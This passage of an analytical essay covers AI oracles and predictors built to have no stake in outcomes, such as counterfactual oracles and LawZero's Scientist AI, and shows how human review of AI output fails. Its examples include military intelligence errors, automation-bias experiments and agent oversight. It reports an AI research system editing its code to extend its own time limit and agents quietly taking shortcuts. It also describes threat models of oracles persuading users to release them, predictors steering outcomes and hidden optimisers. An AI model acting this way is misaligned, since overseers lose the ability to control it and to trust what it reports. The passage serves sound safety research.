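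Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely have sole authority. When each knows something different, giving the person more information can mean that the AI should ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an assistant should always ask a user who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the assistant should run one of the two types of code without asking. The user can then infer from a request for permission that the assistant has the other type, and so make better use of the extra digit.

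Limited communication between the user and the AI can also reduce how often the AI should ask. Garber and colleagues show that such effects persist even when the user doesn't infer anything from being asked. More information can make such a user worse off, which could give even a well-meaning AI a reason to withhold it. These are constructed examples, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice, but they do show that a better-informed reviewer doesn't always lead to more review.

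### The person who signs

A person can keep the right to make a decision after an adviser has come to control it in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does.

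In one model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best, and some projects would be disastrous. A manager who succeeds picks the best project. A manager who fails approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. Suppose the manager succeeds 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, and the subordinate's favourite project is worth, on average, 70% as much to the manager as the best one. The subordinate then determines 72% of the decisions, although the manager signs all of them. The manager gets about 70% of the greatest possible value, compared with 63% for a manager who never investigates.

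The manager is right to sign without understanding the proposal. Refusing would mean having no project, and choosing another one blindly could be a disaster. So a person can approve everything software proposes without being lazy or irrational, because the software knows more and its aims are close enough to the person's. Aghion and Tirole find that overload, urgency, and dividing oversight among several superiors all increase the subordinate's real authority. A doctor reviewing two hundred recommendations on a night shift is overloaded and short of time.

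Keeping formal authority may not matter for some decisions. *Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no choices, such as whether to approve a project, and finds that when the decision maker has no information of their own, useful advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. The adviser recommends every project it likes, including some bad ones, and the decision maker accepts because recommended projects are still good enough on average. Deimen and Szalay describe another case in which the informed party gets its way regardless of who has formal authority. For decisions like these, moving from software that recommends to software that acts would change little, because the person was already following the software's recommendations.

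*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off every decision. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the person may take the blame for results they couldn't control. The same framework suggests delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for those that are costly, risky or hard to reverse.

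A decision maker can sometimes get better advice by sharing control with the adviser. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) considers a decision maker with two related activities. Giving the adviser control of one can make the adviser's information about the other more reliable. This can be worth the loss of control when the activities complement each other, but when they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse and is never the best choice.

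Delegating to human subordinates also gives them a reason to work. Aghion and Tirole show that people gather more information when nobody can overrule them. In 2020, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans applied this to AI by modelling a firm that can give a decision either to an employee or to an AI whose choices are closer to what the firm wants. Employees have less reason to study the options if the AI is likely to decide. A firm that needs their effort may therefore leave the decision with them, and may even prefer a less reliable AI. The same problem could affect human review, since a reviewer who rarely changes the outcome has little reason to look closely.

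*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continually adjusting an AI's authority. Its policy changes how much weight the AI's recommendation receives, compared with an established process, as the quality of the information changes. It relies mainly on externally validated evidence and less on the AI's stated confidence. This is sensible where outcomes reveal mistakes. But in the intensive-care example, where two advisers gave false warnings about the extra care, the unit's records would have shown accurate forecasts, so a policy like this might have given the advisers more authority.

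## Predictors designed to have no stake in the outcome

Better scoring, rival advisers and limits on authority are ways to manage an adviser that gains more from some outcomes than from others. Another approach is to build a predictor that has no stake in the outcome. The only thing the simplest designs change is when the predictor is scored, while the most ambitious design would change how developers train AI.

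### Scoring only unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward if it escapes confinement, and can give at least one answer that would lead its users to let it out. An oracle that simply maximises its reward would give that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle can't gain by doing so. After it answers a question, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure". Nobody then sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

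R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle has already received its zero by the time anyone reads it. The best policy is to report what F will be, on average, if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect F, so the condition that proper scoring rules depend on holds again.

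Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its ordinary profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast if the public saw it. For example, a company with an ordinary profit of 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because publication made each profitable company earn 30% more than predicted. The only published forecast that would have come true for the company in the example was 10.5, and the network's training did not reward it for giving that forecast.

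Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that the person asking never reads it, which is false as soon as they do, and they knew when they asked that they would. *Contest*, a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to these oracles, concedes that the answer may be about "another world, that we don't inhabit".

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is more useful for some questions than for others. A founder who plans to show the forecast to investors needs to know what will happen after they see it. But a safety engineer who asks what will go wrong at a plant wants to prevent it, so a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the warning is a good place to start. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where people want to use a prediction to stop it from coming true.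 It also proposes a variant in which the answer is erased only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

The original design limits what people can ask. An oracle can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if the hospital tests the treatment even when an erasure hides the forecast. After an erasure, the operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because if the first oracle predicted that they would, its forecast would describe a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

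The forum thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* raises three more basic problems. The automatic scorer must resist tampering by a superintelligent machine in the episodes that nobody watches. The oracle must care only about the current question, since an oracle that also cared how well its successors did could still gain by escaping. Learning may also be very slow, because only erased answers are scored, and there might be, for example, one erasure per thousand questions. Training the oracle before deployment would help with the slow learning, but not with the other two problems.

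### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers they consider safe. In the extreme case, the oracle can say only yes or no, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

This oracle's reward can depend on what people do with its answer, so it can help with questions that a counterfactual oracle couldn't. For example, a funder could ask it which research project on a list is most promising, fund that project and a randomly chosen one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

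Splitting a long answer between several oracles can get around a limit on answer length. If each oracle is limited to five bits because that length is considered safe, one can choose among 32 answers, but two together can choose among 1,024. Two harmless halves might combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore allow splitting only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

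Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If the list contains ten banks and the question is which will fail first, naming one might be enough to start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that in such cases the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

### Learning from claims without believing them

Both oracles have goals, and their designers have restricted their rewards or answers. LawZero, a nonprofit, wants to train a predictor that never acquires a goal, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument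 for the predictor's safety.

People write text to persuade, flatter or deceive, and a language model that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate their aims. LawZero would first label every record in the training data as either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems count as facts. For nearly everything else, LawZero would record what was said, who said it and when. If the web were full of pages stating that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn from them about the people who write such pages, and users could ask whether the Earth is flat without getting an imitation of those people.

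The predictor's task is to work out how likely a statement is, given all these records. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and its manufacturer states that it works. If the manufacturer would write this about 95% of working drugs and 80% of useless ones, the statement raises the chance to only 54%. A successful trial, of a kind that succeeds for 80% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones, would then raise it to 95%. The result of such updating is called a Bayesian posterior. In symbols, the predictor aims at

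P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 stands for the probabilities before any data, D_n for the n records, y for the statement in question and x for its context. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large dataset, so a neural network called Q learns to approximate it.

Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as a possible mechanism for the drug. Q then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true, so Q is trained to judge truth even in subjects where almost no records count as facts.

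### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the later effects of a model's outputs never determine which model developers select. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a predictor that can influence the outcome with a Brazil footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to make the prediction come true. Scientist AI's training score depends on a fixed set of past records, so it cannot improve that score by changing the future.

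The rule also applies when developers choose between saved versions of a model. This matters because, in the experiments described earlier, very simple learners began to steer once the training process copied the most successful ones. A laboratory therefore couldn't choose a version because its live forecasts had turned out best, although most people would judge a forecaster that way.

Scientist AI may still predict the effects of its own answers when asked. Records of those effects may also enter a later predictor's dataset as ordinary evidence. An AI's answers can therefore remain influential even when nothing rewards influence, as with the hospital's 10% survival forecast. A predictor that models causes might attribute those patients' deaths to lack of treatment, but consequence-invariance alone doesn't guarantee this.

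An example from Bengio and colleagues shows that accuracy doesn't rule out steering either. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up is whatever the predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so checking accuracy would not reveal steering. A predictor could still take the number to 10 and keep it nearby by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

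Bengio and colleagues' formal definition uses symmetry to exclude this. If swapping up and down gives a future that was equally likely beforehand, training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. A symmetric predictor that announces 75% at −5 must announce 25% at 5, so it can't push the number towards 10 from both places. It could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap but don't analyse how much protection such symmetries would give in a realistic world. They prove that the exact posterior always has the symmetry, but a partly trained predictor almost certainly won't, so they require only that training itself doesn't introduce a preference.

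### Withholding risky answers

A predictor with no stake in the outcome would answer dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones. Scientist AI therefore includes a scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect, which decides what to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. The scaffold then queries the predictor for the probability of serious harm with and without the user getting this answer. Releasing the answer would bring a 30% chance of harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

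The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If releasing the answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to about 30%, it would multiply the odds by about 42. This method can give strange results. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand multiplies the odds by about 100, while a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies them by only 9. A guardrail with a limit of 20 would block the first and allow the second, unless its designers treated all very small risks as equal.

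The guardrail also relies on the assumption that declining to answer is safe. But a doctor with one free bed still has to choose a patient when the software declines to answer. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. Even for an exact posterior, they assume without proof that many answers, each safe enough to release, won't add up to an unacceptable risk.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

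Even if training never rewards steering, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose all the predictors that a random starting point could produce before training are sorted into narrow bands by how badly they do on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

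The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the overall share is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. The hard part is showing that the product is small. The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, and if C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice.

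They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes that share a cause can make R_shell far larger. A predictor that generally underestimated the harm of slow manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason, and if 1% of the predictors in a band had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 1%. Training must include plenty of questions about harm, which should help correct general flaws, but only if the data contain enough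 evidence about slow manipulation.

The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariance. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on the same programme, compares dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play has a probability of about 10^−200 of finding a winning strategy. Yet Go programs learn to win because their training rewards winning. Rarity is therefore good protection only if training provides no information about where the rare cases are.

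Consequence-invariance removes the direct hint, but accidental ones may remain. For example, the machinery that makes a network good at modelling people with goals might also make it more likely to develop goals. C_bad has to cover every such accidental hint. To test the claim that R_shell is small, researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it.

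### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A capable predictor might adopt accuracy as a goal and try to get more computing power or make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training records are fixed, so nothing the predictor does to the world can improve its score. This removes the reward for such a goal, but training on past records can't rule out a predictor that starts trying to influence events after deployment. Safety in that case depends on the argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

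Another worry is that the network could contain a hidden optimiser, a process that pursues its own aim while giving good answers in training. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would have to either show up in the Explainer's stated reasons or make coordinated mistakes about harm, which are rare and raise the training error. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. This reply is less convincing than the one about accuracy, because a hidden optimiser is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of mistakes, and it might make them only in situations that training did not cover.

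The network might also contain information that its answers leave out. Bengio accepts that the design only partly solves this problem, but argues that the remaining failures are tolerable. With enough data and computing power, the predictor might still answer "unknown" when the network contains the answer, but people could trust its confident answers of "true" or "false". Future harm is usually uncertain, so they would instead ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies between, say, 90% and 95%, which has a definite answer. If the predictor answered "unknown", the guardrail would refuse the action.

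This guarantee applies only in the limit, and it requires words to keep their meanings. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the model's internal statements drifts. If "harm" came to mean "harm that somebody reports", the guardrail could confidently approve an answer that hurt people who never complained. Bengio suggested testing whether the predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does.

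Another problem is choosing which forecast to announce when there are several fixed points. Developers would ask the predictor how likely an event would be if it announced 10%, 20% and so on. The answers give the reaction function, and the scaffold then chooses among the fixed points using a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the scaffold would announce 10%, and the bank would probably survive.

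The scaffold would then be deciding the bank's future, although openly. It would also rely on forecasts that nobody can check, because the newspaper prints only one number and nobody sees what the others would have caused. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, accurately evaluating such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, harm from honest mistakes, questions designed to fool the predictor, agents that developers build on top of it, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the data.

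These exclusions matter for LawZero's plans. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the formal paper, proposes using Scientist AI to monitor other companies' most advanced systems and block harmful actions. An agent aiming to get its actions approved would have a strong incentive to look for descriptions of them that fool the guardrail.

Much of Scientist AI is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling of facts and claims must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. Neither paper reports results from such tests, and LawZero's July announcement refers to proposed experiments. In November, Be Giant still said researchers were building the system.

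### Answering with a range

Heitzig would remove the choice between fixed points by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, which it finds by a fixed rule. He doesn't try to stop the answer from influencing the founder in his example, whose startup has fixed points at 10%, 80% and 90%, because she asked the oracle in order to be influenced.

The set must stay correct however the founder uses it. If she hears "10% to 40%" and acts on 30%, the resulting probability of the event must also be between 10% and 40%. Many sets meet this condition, including the useless answer "0% to 100%". Heitzig therefore adds that the set shouldn't contain probabilities that wouldn't result from any way of using it. He proves that there is always a smallest set that meets both conditions, and the oracle reports that set. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set is a single number, as in an ordinary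 forecast.

Suppose the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle announces nothing. The set must then include 40%. Announcing 40% would discourage people enough to lower the chance to 31%, so the set must also include 31%. Announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and the numbers keep falling towards 10%, where they settle. If the oracle has to give an unbroken range, its answer is 10% to 40%.

This range leaves out 90%, although announcing 90% would have made it true, because the startup's chance without any forecast is below 80%, the tipping point between the pessimistic and optimistic futures. If that chance had been 85%, the range would have been 85% to 90%. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling number, which here gives 10% to 90%. Somebody still has to choose a version, but they can do so once, in advance, without knowing which startups will benefit.

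This neutrality makes the forecast less useful to the founder. If she would go ahead only with a better than even chance, "10% to 40%" is enough for her to decide against it, while "10% to 90%" gives her almost no help. The wide range also affects the startup's chances. In Heitzig's model, uncertainty pulls the outcome back towards what would have happened without a forecast, so after hearing "10% to 90%" the founder has about a 41% chance of success. If the oracle had announced 90%, she would have had a 90% chance. That is a large loss if the oracle is harmless. Accepting it makes more sense with a powerful system whose preferences nobody can check, because a system that can choose the founder's future for her benefit could also do so for other reasons.

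Heitzig suggests that Scientist AI's guardrail could use ranges too. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would allow an answer with a harm estimate of 1% to 3% and block one with an estimate of 10% to 20%. It could refer an answer with an estimate of 2% to 20% to a person, so wider ranges would give people more cases to review.

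## Whether human review stops a bad report

Referring a doubtful answer to a person helps only if that person can tell whether it is wrong. Much of the case for AI that only advises likewise assumes that the person deciding whether to act on its output will notice a mistake and refuse.

Human review can stop a bad report only if the reviewer has enough time to check it, has another source of information, is competent enough to recognise a mistake, has the authority to reject the report, and is willing to use that authority. If each of these five conditions held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59% of cases. The conditions aren't independent, though, since a reviewer in a hurry is also less likely to look for other information.

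A reviewer who approves a report because the software has more information may be acting sensibly, like the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, which can happen even when the reviewer has that evidence.

### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

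According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. One source said the report "almost started a war". Commanders began planning an interception. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

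Much about the case is still unknown. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, and its article didn't give the ship's destination (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built by the government, and the Defense Department would not discuss specific intelligence reports (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). It is also unclear exactly how the analyst used AI or what led officials to take a closer look (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026).

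If CNN's sources are right, review failed at most steps in the chain. The analyst, whose job was to judge intelligence, missed the mistake, and so did the people who received the report and the people who planned the boarding. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this, because there was time to organise an operation and launch aircraft.

There were far fewer independent checks than there were readers. If three people each have a 60% chance of catching an error and they check independently, all three will miss it about 6% of the time. But if the only clue is in the raw intelligence and none of them opens it, they will all miss the error every time.

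Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, but it fits the commanders less well, because officials apparently learned only at the end that AI had produced the report. They probably trusted it because it looked like any other intelligence report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers never questioned where their data came from, and that AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about the source.

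The case also supports the opposite view, that review worked. Somebody went back to the evidence and nobody boarded the ship, so the mistake wasted some preparation and flying time instead of causing a confrontation with China. If the chatbot had been able to order the operation itself, perhaps nobody would have opened the file. But the military was also fortunate that it had chosen a boarding, because a boarding party takes time to assemble. A missile strike based on the same report might have left no time for a second look.

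The second view is correct about this one report, but it gives little basis for predicting what will happen with the next one, because errors that nobody catches don't become near misses. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody can calculate how often review succeeds without knowing how many such errors went unnoticed.

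### The strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The US has not officially acknowledged responsibility. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the US responsible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

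The accounts agree most closely that the intelligence was out of date. The Associated Press reported this, citing people familiar with the preliminary investigation, and Bloomberg found that military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A planner working from the same entry without AI could have made the same mistake.

Reports on the bombing of an Iranian school disagree about whether AI was to blame. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans. A later Bloomberg investigation listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation,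 but its headline goes well beyond the findings. Pentagon officials say that the Maven Smart System, the targeting software used in the war, doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on every strike.

If that is right, somebody approved this strike, and the reports differ on why. CNN (2026) reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, then approved strikes, including this one. On that account, which comes from three sources, the reviewers had the information and the authority to stop the strike but were unwilling to act on the warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes Los Angeles Times reporting that the military had missed a note identifying one target as a school. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional step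 that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

Better software might have shown the note to a reviewer who would otherwise have missed it, but it would have done little to stop a commander who could dismiss a warning and carry on. A rule that blocks any strike based on an expired entry until someone checks the site again would address both failures.

Reviewers may also have had little time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single panel approving them one after another would have had 86 seconds for each. The actual time per target is unknown because several panels can work at once and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*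 (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli personnel had often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Keating notes that they reportedly did so despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. The article relied on six unnamed intelligence officers and described reviews of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources.

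If the officers' description is accurate, a longer review or more reviewers wouldn't have helped much without a different check. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the software has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has confused one man with another or that the man isn't a militant.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong, so they can measure how often people follow it, which wartime reporting can't do. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied security decisions by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some participants received suggestions from either a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among the people who knew most.

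A short introduction to AI could therefore make new reviewers worse at the job by making them overconfident instead of cautious. The participants came from the general public, though, so the results don't show how trained officers behave.

Professional expertise does help. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort breast scans into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

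| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Beginner and veteran radiologists did about equally well when the software's suggestions were right, so a hospital with reliable software might never find out which of its radiologists could catch a mistake. Even the veterans chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of these errors may have been slight, since neighbouring categories can be close.

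Doctors trained in AI are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including practice in judging AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw the original recommendations, while the other saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

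The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. Both groups received sound recommendations for the other three cases. If they scored equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 23 percentage points. Even after that large drop, the average on the altered cases would be roughly 60%, so many of the doctors must have resisted at least some of the bad advice. Everyone in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

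*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether more time or better pay protects people from an AI's mistakes, in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. Later experiments added time pressure, or payment for correct answers together with feedback. These changed overall accuracy, but a faulty assistant still made people less accurate.

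Based on the figures from the first experiment, the assistant improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. People may therefore have good reason to keep using such an assistant, even though it makes them worse at the cases reviewers are meant to catch.

Reviewers also accept more errors when rejecting a suggestion takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Requiring some participants to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An approval screen probably has the same effect if accepting takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, which suggests that an organisation shouldn't choose its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers.

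Given these differences, no single figure can describe how often people accept bad advice. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research that puts the rate at 60–80% in high-stakes settings, but the radiologists' results suggest that it can vary widely even among people doing the same task.

### Reviewing work with many steps

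A radiologist reviews one suggestion about one image, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal, and the reviewer often sees only the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines what oversight of such agents requires. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

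A finished result may contain no sign of what the system did to produce it. In an earlier case, Sakana AI built the AI Scientist to automate research and limited how long its experiments could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results would have had no reason to suspect this.

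Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components. The user must know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, be able to control it, and intervene in time. Companies tend to supply only the last, through a pause button or a request for approval, but a user who can't tell that an agent is deleting the wrong files has no reason to pause it.

They also point out that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 pieces of work a day. If one in 20 contains an error, the reviewer sees two or three errors a day and stays in practice. If one in 2,000 does, the reviewer goes about 40 working days between errors, and every approval in between is correct.

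When such a reviewer misses something, the organisation can blame them for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Passi and Singh would instead divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders would make results easier to trace to the steps that produced them, and would add pauses where a person can inspect the work. Organisations would give reviewers time, training and authority, and would have the right to obtain records after an incident.

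These proposals are sensible, but Passi and Singh also claim that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes. Their fieldwork is better evidence that oversight is difficult than that it will always be necessary. The need for oversight doesn't make people better at it if they can't follow what an agent is doing.

### Reviewers who can be talked round

In most of these experiments the bad advice was fixed, but a capable model can argue back when a person doubts it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI therefore influenced what people did as well as what they said they believed.

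Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

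The small covert effect eases the worry that an assistant could slowly change its users' minds without their noticing, although the experiment covered one kind of topic over two months. The experiment is less reassuring about human review, because a doctor who asks the software to justify its recommendation is having something like the open conversation. Knowing that the answer is a case for the recommendation may not protect the doctor much.

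Persuasive software helps a reviewer when it is right, but it causes a problem if it is almost as convincing when it is wrong. Suppose that a recommendation has a 95% chance of being right, and that the software can convince the reviewer of 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. If the software convinces the reviewer, the chance that the recommendation is right is still only 95.5%, although the reviewer feels much surer than before.

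Views on economic policy are also easier to change than beliefs about things people can check. An inspector standing next to the Chinese ship's cargo would not have believed it was nuclear components, however eloquent the argument. Reviewers are most vulnerable to persuasion when they have only the software's own explanation to go on.

### When review helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

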